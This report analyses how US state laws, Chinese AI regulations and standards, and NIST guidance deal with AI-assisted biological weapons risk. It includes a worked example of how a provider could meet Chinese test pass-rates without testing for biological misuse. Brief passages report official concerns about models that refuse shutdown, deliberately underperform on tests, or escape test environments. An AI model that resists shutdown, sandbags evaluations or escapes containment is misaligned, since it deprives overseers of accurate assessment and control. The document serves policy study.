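The worked example shows that the main weakness of these laws is that a company can discover its model would help someone make a biological weapon, publish a summary, and still release the model. Critics can fairly argue that the laws require companies to disclose danger rather than prevent it.

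The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended Act has no such ban. But developers would have judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, so a careless or dishonest company could have avoided the original ban by deciding that the risk was reasonable.

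Defenders of the disclosure approach reply that legislators do not yet know enough to write good safety rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence for better laws later. According to the Daily Herald, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards, not by banning them or leaving them alone.

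The air travel comparison also supports the critics, since regulators certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers and none of the state laws requires similar certification for a model.

The argument about evidence is stronger, especially since the laboratory trials have settled little about uplift. A legislature that set a biological threshold today might block harmless models or miss dangerous ones. But incident reports are a poor way to gather evidence about biological weapons, because the first reportable incident could be a mass-casualty attack. Hacking, by contrast, produces many small incidents that officials can learn from.

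States could address this without a ban by requiring developers to tell officials confidentially, within days, when a model crosses the developer's own biological threshold. Developers would not have to publish sensitive details, and officials would have time to act under other powers. New York may be able to do this most easily because its new office can already consider additional reporting requirements.

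### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. According to IAPP, the order relies mainly on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

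An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. A state can also choose to keep its AI law and lose some funding. The order did not stop New York from enacting the RAISE Act that month, or Illinois and California from passing further laws in 2026.

The FRONTIER Act is a greater threat to the state laws than presidential action is, because Congress, unlike the president, can preempt them. The version introduced in July would replace all three. Developers would then still have a binding duty that names biological weapons only if the federal definition of catastrophic risk named them. Representative Trahan's rewrite would leave stricter state laws in place, which might preserve Illinois's audit requirement.

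The states have also prepared for federal rules that do not override theirs. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois has a similar provision, but only for federal standards that also require independent audits. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. If the congressional term ends without a vote on the bill, the New York and Illinois laws will be in force before Congress can try again.

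## Chinese rules on training data and model answers

Chinese rules regulate what a model may answer, while the American state laws leave that decision to developers and require them to disclose what they know about a model's dangers. The Interim Measures ban several kinds of output and set conditions on training data. A technical standard specifies how many questions a provider should put to its model and what share of the answers must be acceptable. These rules cover biological misuse only under general headings such as national security.

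### Banned content under Article 4

Article 4 contains the main ban. In the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), it covers content that "laws and administrative regulations" prohibit and lists examples. The English omits the verb, so it reads almost like a statement of values, but a Chinese copy, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), includes the words for "must not generate" (不得生成).

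Neither Article 4 nor any other article names biological weapons, pathogens or toxins. Several headings could still cover them:

- **National security.** The article bans content that endangers national security and interests. Instructions for a biological weapon fit this heading best.
- **Terrorism.** The ban is on advocating terrorism or extremism. A technical answer with no political message may not advocate anything.
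- **Violence.** This heading appears beside obscenity and ethnic hatred, so it seems aimed at content that glorifies violence more than at technical help.
- **Health.** A separate clause forbids endangering the physical and psychological well-being of others. It would suit the victims of an attack, but it appears in a list of personal rights such as privacy and reputation.

The reference to other laws also limits the ban. A virology paper is normally legal to publish, so a chatbot that summarises one accurately is probably not generating prohibited content, even if the reader means harm. Article 4 applies to what an answer contains, while the test in California's SB 53 is whether a model gives expert-level assistance with a weapon. The California test fits biology better because much of the danger lies in helping a particular person with a particular problem.

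### What providers must do about data and dangerous answers

Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, get consent for personal information, and work to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. None of this requires them to exclude dangerous scientific material. Peer-reviewed papers on pathogens, for example, would do well on accuracy and would probably count as lawfully sourced.

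The duties become stricter once the service is running. Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content, so a company cannot easily blame the user who asked the question. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities.

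A Chinese provider that found its public chatbot giving instructions for a weapon would therefore probably have to report this even if nobody had been hurt. A California developer in the same situation would usually have no incident to report. But the Chinese duty applies only if the answer is illegal content, and it is unclear whether it covers an answer that the company's own testers obtained before launch.

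Inspectors can question providers about training data, and could use this power to find out what biological data went into a model. If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can arrange technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking access from mainland China.

The Measures' own penalties go no further than suspending the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final version dropped the fines and the power to end the service that were in the April 2023 draft. A single dangerous answer would probably lead to an order to fix the model.

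IAPP's *China's new AI rules* fairly describes the Measures as focused mainly on content safety, algorithm governance and data protection. Their general wording lets officials act on a biological case but gives developers little idea of what to look for.

### The sentence that named biological weapons

TC260 published its technical document on generative AI services, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. The document turned the Measures into tests that a provider could run before filing. Research institutes helped to draft it, as did companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu AI (now known abroad as Z.ai).

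Its fourth chapter does mention biological weapons. In CSET's translation, providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. They are also to focus on security risks such as the use of AI to write malware or "create biological or chemical weapons".

However, the document required providers to assess their compliance only with chapters 5 to 8. The sentence on weapons was in chapter 4, and the document gave no test, threshold or list of questions for it. A provider could therefore complete the assessment, have the three responsible managers sign it, and submit it without mentioning biology.

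GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, has no chapter of general provisions, and its full text mentions neither biological nor chemical weapons. *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reports that the final standard kept most of the core provisions of its public draft and added detail on newer practices such as synthetic training data.

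The drafters may have dropped the sentence because an assessor could not check it, or because they thought the Governance Framework was a better place for long-term risks. Either way, the standard officials now use in filing gives providers less reason to think about biological weapons than its predecessor did.

A companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers data for training and fine-tuning. The Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* is the draft version. The state issued the final version in April 2025, but the draft's translators had not found a public copy of the full final text, so anyone relying on public documents could not check whether it added anything on biology.

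### The 31 risks and the size of the tests

Both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 list the same 31 risks in five groups. Providers need three main tools to test for them: a library of keywords for finding bad content, a bank of questions for checking the model's answers, and a bank of questions that the model should refuse. The newer standard, in CSET's translation, sets a minimum for each risk, which gives these totals for each group:

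| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords | Content questions | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | 1,600 | 400 | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | No minimum | 100 | No minimum |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | No minimum | 140 | No minimum |
| Unmet needs of specialised services | 2 | No minimum | 40 | No minimum |
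| Sum of these minimums | 31 | 2,500 | 1,130 | 340 |
| Required total | | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The provider can choose how to make up the difference between the last two rows. In the bank of content questions, for example, it can assign 2,000 - 1,130 = 870 questions to any of the risks.

The first group includes national security, terrorism, violence and a catch-all category for other content that laws and regulations prohibit. The fourth group includes endangering someone's physical or mental health. A provider that wanted to test for biological misuse could put its questions under any of these categories, but the list contains no instruction to do so.

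The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse. These cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and geography, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. They are meant to stop a company from passing the safety tests with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

The standard's assessment methods then set these samples and pass rates:

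- **Training data, checked by people:** at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, of which at least 96% must be free of the listed risks.
- **Training data, checked by software:** at least 10% of the data of each type, of which at least 98% must be free of them.
- **Content questions:** at least 1,000 questions with people judging the answers and at least 1,000 with software judging them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each test.
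- **Questions to refuse:** at least 300, of which the model must refuse at least 95%.
- **Questions not to refuse:** at least 300, of which the model may refuse at most 5%.

These figures are nearly the same as in TC260-003. The older document required a sample of 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, and separate tests with keywords and with classification models, which sort text into categories. The newer standard combines the keyword and classification tests into one technical check.

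Providers must also examine each source of data before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy information", they must not use it. That term refers mainly to the first 29 risks on the list, so a database of lawful research on dangerous pathogens would probably pass. The rule's drafters very likely had websites in mind.

The standard requires testing the model's direct output, before any other processing, so in principle a provider cannot pass by putting a filter in front of an unsafe model. This matters for open-weight models because a refusal trained into the model remains when someone downloads it, at least until that person removes it.

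### How a service could pass without a question about pathogens

A company with a text chatbot could meet every numerical minimum in the standard without mentioning a pathogen in either question bank. Suppose its 50 questions on national security cover state secrets and military bases, its 50 on terrorism ask the model to praise past attacks, and its 50 on violence and obscenity ask for cruel or sexual stories. Its 20 questions on physical and mental health cover self-harm and fake cures. The company could then fill the 870 spare places with more questions about politics and build the refusal bank in the same way.

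The company then gets these results:

- People check 4,000 items of training data and find 3,880 clean: 3,880 / 4,000 = 97%. The software check finds 98.5% clean.
- People accept 930 of 1,000 answers, or 93%. The software accepts 940, or 94%.
- The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions that it should refuse: 288 / 300 = 96%.
- It refuses nine of the 300 that it should answer, or 3%.

The service passes all of these tests, but they don't show the company what its chatbot would tell someone who wanted to make a biological weapon.

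Adding some questions about pathogens might not change the outcome. Suppose the company replaces 20 questions in each bank with requests for help with a biological weapon, and the model gives a dangerous answer to every one. A random sample of 1,000 from the 2,000 content questions would include about 10 of these requests. If the model answers 93% of the other 990 questions acceptably, people will accept about 921 answers, or 92.1%, above the required 90%.

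A sample of 300 questions from the refusal bank would contain about 12 of the new ones. A model that answered all 12, and so failed every biological question in the sample, would still pass the test with a refusal rate of 96% if it refused the other 288.

The pass rates count every failure the same, so an insult to people from another province lowers the score as much as working instructions for a weapon. That may be reasonable for ordinary content moderation, where the harm depends largely on how much bad material gets through. But in biology, one accurate answer to someone who intends harm could do more damage than thousands of offensive answers.

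The example shows the least that a provider could do. Officials can try the service during filing and ask it anything. Providers must also update their question banks at least once a month in line with current security needs, so the authorities could ask providers to add biological questions without rewriting the standard. It would be more reliable to make biological weapons a separate risk with its own questions and a much higher pass rate.

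Officials may have been slow to set such a test partly because the likelihood of an attack is hard to estimate. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, includes the use of AI for biochemical weapons among the events whose probability is difficult to calculate. But testing what a model can do does not require such an estimate, and the report also describes tests disguised as routine tasks to find hidden abilities in high-risk fields such as chemistry and biology.

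### When the standard expects an answer

GB/T 45654-2025 requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy information, and to answer all other questions.

The refusal rule would clearly cover an open request for a biological weapon, but it might not cover a question about why a laboratory procedure failed, because thousands of students have the same problem. Under a literal reading of the standard, the model should answer that question. Some American developers accept that filters meant to stop dangerous requests will also block some legitimate biology. A Chinese provider that did the same could be departing from the standard's wording, though the required tests would probably not reveal this unless the "health" questions happened to cover some of the blocked material.

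There is a good argument for the Chinese approach, since biologists need useful tools and a company worried about its filing would otherwise have a strong incentive to refuse too many questions. But the word "obviously" makes the rule weakest against a careful attacker, who would split a dangerous project into ordinary-looking questions.

Monitoring users could catch some of these people. Providers must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the newer standard lets each provider set and announce its own. Either limit works only if the provider's software flags biological requests, and the keyword requirements include no biological terms.

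### The Biosecurity Law

Article 61 of China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, stockpile, possess or use biological weapons. It also forbids inciting, funding or assisting others, by any means, to develop or obtain them.

The ban on assistance applies to AI companies as it does to everyone else. A company that knowingly used its model to help a customer build a weapon would break the law. It is less clear whether a company would break the law if its chatbot helped a stranger build one without anyone at the company noticing. The ban is broad, but it would be hard to argue that a company assisted a project it did not know about, especially if it had taken reasonable precautions.

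Article 62 directs government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that someone could use for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to supervise these items more closely. "Technologies" might be broad enough to include some AI models. Officials could regulate a listed model more directly than under the Interim Measures, even if its developer did not offer a public service.

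The law otherwise deals mostly with laboratories, biotechnology research, disease outbreaks and genetic resources. It does not require model developers to test for biological misuse, filter training data or report dangerous capabilities. It matters to the AI rules mainly because it helps officials argue that other laws' content bans cover instructions for a biological weapon.

### The Criminal Law

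The Criminal Law punishes releasing infectious pathogens, and unlawfully making, trading, transporting or storing them in ways that endanger public safety. The most serious cases can carry the death penalty. Preparing a terrorist attack and teaching others how to commit crimes are separate offences. Prosecutors could use these provisions against someone who built a weapon with a chatbot's help, or against a developer who deliberately taught a customer to build one.

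Two further offences apply more directly to technology companies. Article 287-2 covers anyone who gives technical support to people they know are using information networks to commit crimes. Article 286-1 covers network service providers that fail to meet their legal duties to manage information security, ignore an official order to correct the failure, and so cause serious consequences such as the wide spread of illegal information. Each offence carries up to three years in prison, and a company can be fined.

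Article 286-1 comes closest to making a breach of the rules on model answers a crime. If officials found that a chatbot was giving out weapon instructions and ordered the provider to fix it, refusing could be a crime, but only if a serious result followed. Neither offence requires a developer to look for biological dangers in advance.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and contains the country's first provision on AI in a national law of this kind. Under that provision, Article 20, the state supports basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a newspaper article by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng that quotes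 the provision.

All of these are tasks for the state. The article does not mention biology or place any duties on developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* likewise found that the new clause signalled continued attention to AI safety without adding legal requirements. The clause may still matter later, because ministries can cite it when they write more detailed rules.

The amendments to penalties could have more immediate effects. For the most serious cases, they raised the maximum fine for network operators that fail to deal with prohibited information to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is more than California's maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the duty to deal with such information mainly concerns what users publish, so it is less clear how it applies to an answer a chatbot gives privately to one person.

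Zou reports that China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, with rules on matters such as face-swapping and voice cloning. Lawsuits over these matters are common, unlike lawsuits over biological weapons.

### The mandatory standard on AI agents

China is now drafting a standard that would have stronger legal force than GB/T 45654-2025. In 2026 the Standardization Administration of China ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards, including one on basic security requirements for applications of AI agents (*国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*, 2026). Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first mandatory national standard of its kind in the world, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

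Once in force, the standard would ban the sale or provision of products that fail to meet it. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that the standard would extend Chinese regulation beyond content moderation and training data to systems that can act on their own. The same month, standard setters published draft requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools.

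The preparatory work suggests that the drafters have risks from agents in mind. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents, which identified data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control" as risks. The agencies want developers to be able to detect, interrupt and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report by a major standards body that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards.

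Public accounts of the mandatory standard do not mention biological weapons. The standard could still reduce biological misuse through controls on which tools an agent may use and records of what it did, even if the drafters were thinking mainly of hacking. An agent that can order materials or run specialised biological software gives an attacker more help than a chatbot that only produces text. The controls and records would do less to stop a person from asking for advice and then carrying it out by hand.

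### Frontier risks and a general AI law

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that frontier risks, meaning severe risks from the most advanced models, had appeared in Chinese plans for technical standards by early 2025. Concordia AI noted that later guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned such risks only briefly. In a September 2026 headline in *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI combined with biology.

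There is still no sign of a draft national standard devoted to CBRN risks. Until one appears, providers will find more guidance on testing models for biological misuse in voluntary frameworks and published research than in the standards officials use for filing.

A general AI law could create a clearer duty, but it does not seem close. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on laws for the healthy development of AI, according to the commentary *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The plan also mentioned legislation on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, as reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human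 control*, but such research usually comes well before a bill.

Concordia AI interpreted the earlier plans to mean that China had not given up on legislation but preferred to build a wider set of laws and regulations gradually. Scholars have moved faster, and a group based at Nanjing University recently became the third to publish a model AI law. These model laws can influence the eventual bill, but they have no legal force, so a clause on biological weapons in one of them would not bind any developer.

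### The American approach to dangerous answers

No US federal rule specifies which biological questions a model must refuse or which biological data a developer must leave out of training, so companies can decide both for themselves. CAICT's report describes federal lawmakers as cautious and notes that the states have been more active, but the state laws on catastrophic risk do not specify what models must refuse either.

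US federal criminal law explicitly covers biological weapons and applies to both people and companies. Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. It also covers knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to do so, as well as attempts and conspiracies.

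Another provision, section 842(p), is closer to what a chatbot does. It forbids teaching someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information on the subject, if the person responsible either intends it to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

Both provisions depend on what a person knew or intended, so carelessness in training or testing a model would not be enough for a conviction. When a chatbot answers a user's question, probably nobody at the company knows that the conversation took place. But if employees learned that a particular customer was planning an attack and kept the account open, prosecutors could argue that the company knew what its service was doing.

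Chinese officials do not need to prove such knowledge to order a provider to correct its model. The Interim Measures are therefore better for fixing a dangerous chatbot before anyone is hurt, provided somebody discovers the problem. In the United States, a federal ban on dangerous answers would need a new legal basis and could face a First Amendment challenge, since much of the relevant science is lawful to publish. A ban on tailored help with a weapon would be easier to defend than a ban on a whole subject.

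## Risk frameworks and guidance without legal force

China's binding rules on AI model outputs do not name biological weapons, and no US federal rule requires developers to test models for biological weapons risks. Both governments address these risks much more explicitly in non-binding documents. China has TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version. The United States has a draft guide from the standards institute NIST and a short biosecurity section in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

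### How the Governance Framework works

TC260, guided by the CAC, has published a version of the Framework every September since 2024, during China's National Cybersecurity Week. The Framework lists the risks of AI, matches them with technical countermeasures, and sets out measures for the authorities and safety guidelines for those who develop, supply or use AI. AGORA's database record, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), classes the first version as applying mainly to the private sector.

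Companies helped write the Framework, which is meant to guide them. Sheehan and Singer found that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0发布* (2026), the official notice, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre as leading participants, alongside other research institutes and companies. The Framework is therefore a reasonable guide to what Chinese officials and industry can agree on.

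### Version 1.0 on weapons and training data

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, provides an English copy, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). According to its introduction, the framework was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI.

The framework's drafters put biological weapons under a heading that DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) translates as "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses. They warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had described almost the same danger less than a year earlier,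 in its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

Version 1.0 proposed two technical countermeasures that named these weapons. It recommended that developers select training data strictly enough to exclude sensitive data about the weapons. It also recommended that AI companies get better at tracing the end use of their systems, to prevent anyone from using them to make weapons of mass destruction.

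The drafters also wanted the authorities to register AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning power, but they gave no figure. China still has no general duty to register powerful models, because its filing rules depend on whether a service can influence public opinion.

The advice on training data is the most specific biological measure in the document, but TC260 did not define "sensitive data" or explain how a developer should check that it had removed enough. The term could cover anything from weapons manuals alone to much of modern virology, including papers that vaccine researchers need.

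Filtering of this kind can work, at least in small models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models kept their other abilities, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This is encouraging for open-weight models, because users can remove a trained refusal more easily than they can add knowledge the model never had. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

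### Version 2.0 on retrieval and terrorism

Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, has a longer passage on weapons. The passage's heading, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The drafters acknowledged that training data usually contain basic scientific knowledge relevant to such weapons, and warned that extremist groups and terrorists might use AI to obtain that knowledge. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models are trained on dual-use knowledge.

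The drafters were particularly concerned about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while preparing an answer. This could help a terrorist even if the model had learned little about weapons in training, since the model could find and explain material that is hard for a beginner to follow.

Like version 1.0, version 2.0 advises developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. This is the main countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer report, but it does not stop a model from fetching the same information from the internet, a weakness that the *Deep Ignorance* experiments also found. To act on the warning about retrieval, developers would also have to restrict which sources the model can search, or check its answers before users see them.

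Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. The comparison is fair for the document as a whole, which has more than 30 measures arranged by stage, from research and development to everyday use, but too generous for biological weapons. Version 2.0 describes the danger better, but its sentence on training data is much the same as the one from the year before.

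Version 2.0 also discussed open-weight models in more depth and warned that criminals could more easily train "malicious models" from them. In response, it proposed better assessment of how security flaws spread from a base model to the products built on it. Sheehan and Singer find this response unsatisfying. It is especially weak for biological misuse, where the dangerous feature may be a useful scientific ability rather than a flaw.

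### Grading risks in version 2.0

DLA Piper noted in 2024 that version 1.0 sorted risks by type without assigning levels to them, unlike the European Union's AI Act. Version 2.0 introduced five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the level:

- the situation in which people use the AI system;
- how intelligent the system is;
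- how widely people use it.

The third factor, scale, is a poor measure of biological danger. A customer-service chatbot with 50 million users scores higher on it than a scientific assistant with 200, but one user with the right help could be enough for an attack. The other two factors could raise the scientific assistant's level if the grader considered how the model could be misused as well as its intended use.

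TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt the system to their own fields. This makes sense for an AI tool in a hospital or a power station, where a regulator already knows the sector. But biological misuse of a general-purpose chatbot belongs to no single sector, so each regulator could reasonably expect another to deal with it.

### Version 3.0 and the turn to agents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The preface raises concerns about automated cyberattacks, digital failures that spread into the physical world, and models that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. It does not mention biological weapons among these new dangers.

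The catalogue of application risks now lists agents first, then robots and other AI systems with bodies, then AI's effects on cybersecurity. One passage describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and entered real computer systems. Hiding abilities matters for biology too, because if a model deliberately does badly when it detects a test, its developer could wrongly conclude that it cannot help with a biological weapon.

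Version 3.0 is also more direct about safeguards, noting that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-weight models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models for safeguards that their makers design alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. According to an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), version 3.0 lists prohibited conduct in the downloading and use of open-weight models. The list can warn users but cannot make the conduct unlawful, because version 3.0 has no legal force.

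The general principles include a new aim of studying "consensus guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks. This aim is aspirational, since the clause does not assign the work to anyone, set a deadline, or specify which catastrophes the guidelines should cover. A separate principle calls for timely action against risks to national security and to human survival and development, which would include a large-scale biological attack.

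Version 3.0's list of data risks covers false and biased content, unclear sources, bad labelling, poisoned data, mishandled personal information and poor synthetic data. It does not list weapons knowledge separately, but this means little on its own because earlier versions treated weapons knowledge as a risk of how people apply AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, reports that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate. The commentary also lists concerns more specific to Beijing, such as ideological security and foreign export controls, but does not describe any particular advice on biology. Analysts have described version 2.0's treatment of biological weapons in more detail than any other version's, but its wording may not have carried over to version 3.0.

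Version 3.0 continues to grade risks by situation, intelligence and scale. OhmyNews describes five levels, with more detailed rules for individual industries to follow.

### Who should act, and what happens if they don't

CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes how version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework divides the work. Government departments improve rules, standards and monitoring. Companies have the main responsibility and should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes an assessment system in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks.

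Parts of that system do not exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the same broadcaster that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards. Without such tests, outsiders have to rely on a company's own claim that it has excluded weapons data.

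The Framework imposes no duties. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260 in its announcement, which Geopolitechs reproduces in English. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products and companies.

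Such informal use could matter a great deal to a Chinese company that depends on good relations with the CAC. It still carries much less weight than officials' use of GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard for filing, because that standard includes questions to ask and pass rates to meet. To apply the Framework's advice on biology, an official would first have to decide what counts as sensitive data. The advice is therefore aspirational until a particular company commits to following it.

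### How far the ideas have passed into standards

TC260 usually starts by naming a risk in the Framework. It then plans a standard, invites companies and institutes to help draft it, and publishes a draft for comment before the final version.

Labelling of AI-generated content has already gone through these steps, and risk grading has started on them. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading, according to Sheehan and Singer.

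Guidance on AI agents has moved furthest towards binding rules. China published a technical document on agents' digital identities, GB/Z 185-2026, before version 3.0 came out, according to OhmyNews. Another standard on agents, now in preparation, will be mandatory. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Version 3.0 described the same problem two weeks later.

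China's standards work has not made comparable progress on biology. No draft national standard on biological misuse has appeared, and GB/T 45654-2025 omits even the brief mention of biological weapons in TC260's 2024 technical document.

The difference has practical causes. An inspector can see whether a video carries a label, or whether an agent has an identity and a working stop button. Checking a model for dangerous biological knowledge takes specialists, and the list of forbidden data would itself be sensitive. Officials can also react to publicly documented incidents involving rogue agents, while there has been no comparable public case of biological misuse.

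### A forecast of rules or a statement of concern

Analysts disagree about whether to read the Framework mainly as a plan for China's own regulators or as a message to other governments.

The availability of English text suggests that the framework is meant for a foreign audience. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 came with official English translations, and version 3.0 has English text in the same volume. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, presented version 2.0 to English readers in a state newspaper as guidance for the world. The day after version 3.0's release, a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited it when reporters asked about American warnings that AI could escape human control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Citing it allowed him to present China as a responsible power without announcing any new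 restriction on Chinese companies.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework's main audience is domestic. TC260 releases it at a domestic event, and in 2025 China used the United Nations meetings a week later to promote a different initiative. The record on labelling is stronger evidence, because a document written only for diplomats would not need to be followed by a standards plan four months later. Sheehan and Singer also cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who described the discussion of extreme risks to Chinese readers as one of the most important changes in version 2.0.

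The Framework has been a good forecast of standards for agents and labelling, but on biological weapons it has so far remained a statement of concern, two years after the first warning. Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks, and that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. A risk that officials mention but rank low could remain only in the Framework for many years. An alarming test result or an attack elsewhere could quickly raise its rank, and drafters could then build on the existing text.

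Forecasts also call for caution because, according to Geopolitechs, the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding laws since its generative AI rules, and uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence over the field. On this account, the Framework partly takes the place of regulation.

### NIST's draft guide to misuse

The closest American counterpart is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, wrote it after Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to prepare guidance for developers. The first draft was published in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025. Both drafts describe voluntary practices for preventing deliberate misuse, with biological weapons among the leading examples.

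The guide has seven objectives. A developer that applied them to biology would proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Anticipate misuse.** List the kinds of people who might want help with a biological weapon. Before training, estimate the new model's abilities from those of existing models.
2. **Plan.** Decide how much risk would be unacceptable and what the company will do if the model gets close to it.
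3. **Prevent theft.** Protect the weights in proportion to the harm a thief could do with them.
4. **Measure the risk.** Test what the model can do, and have red teams try to get round its safeguards.
5. **Manage the risk before release.** Add safeguards that match the measured risk, and hold the model back if they are inadequate.
6. **Watch for misuse after release.** Look for evidence of it, respond, and give outsiders a way to report problems.
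7. **Be transparent.** Publish information about the risks and how the company manages them.

The second draft added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and gave more attention to "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could do without it. Marginal risk is close to the idea of uplift, and it is small if a novice can get the same help from a textbook or an older model.

When many companies release models under this approach, each can argue that its model adds little to the one before, even as the total help available to an attacker grows. A developer could avoid this problem by comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with ordinary internet access, as the laboratory trial on uplift did.

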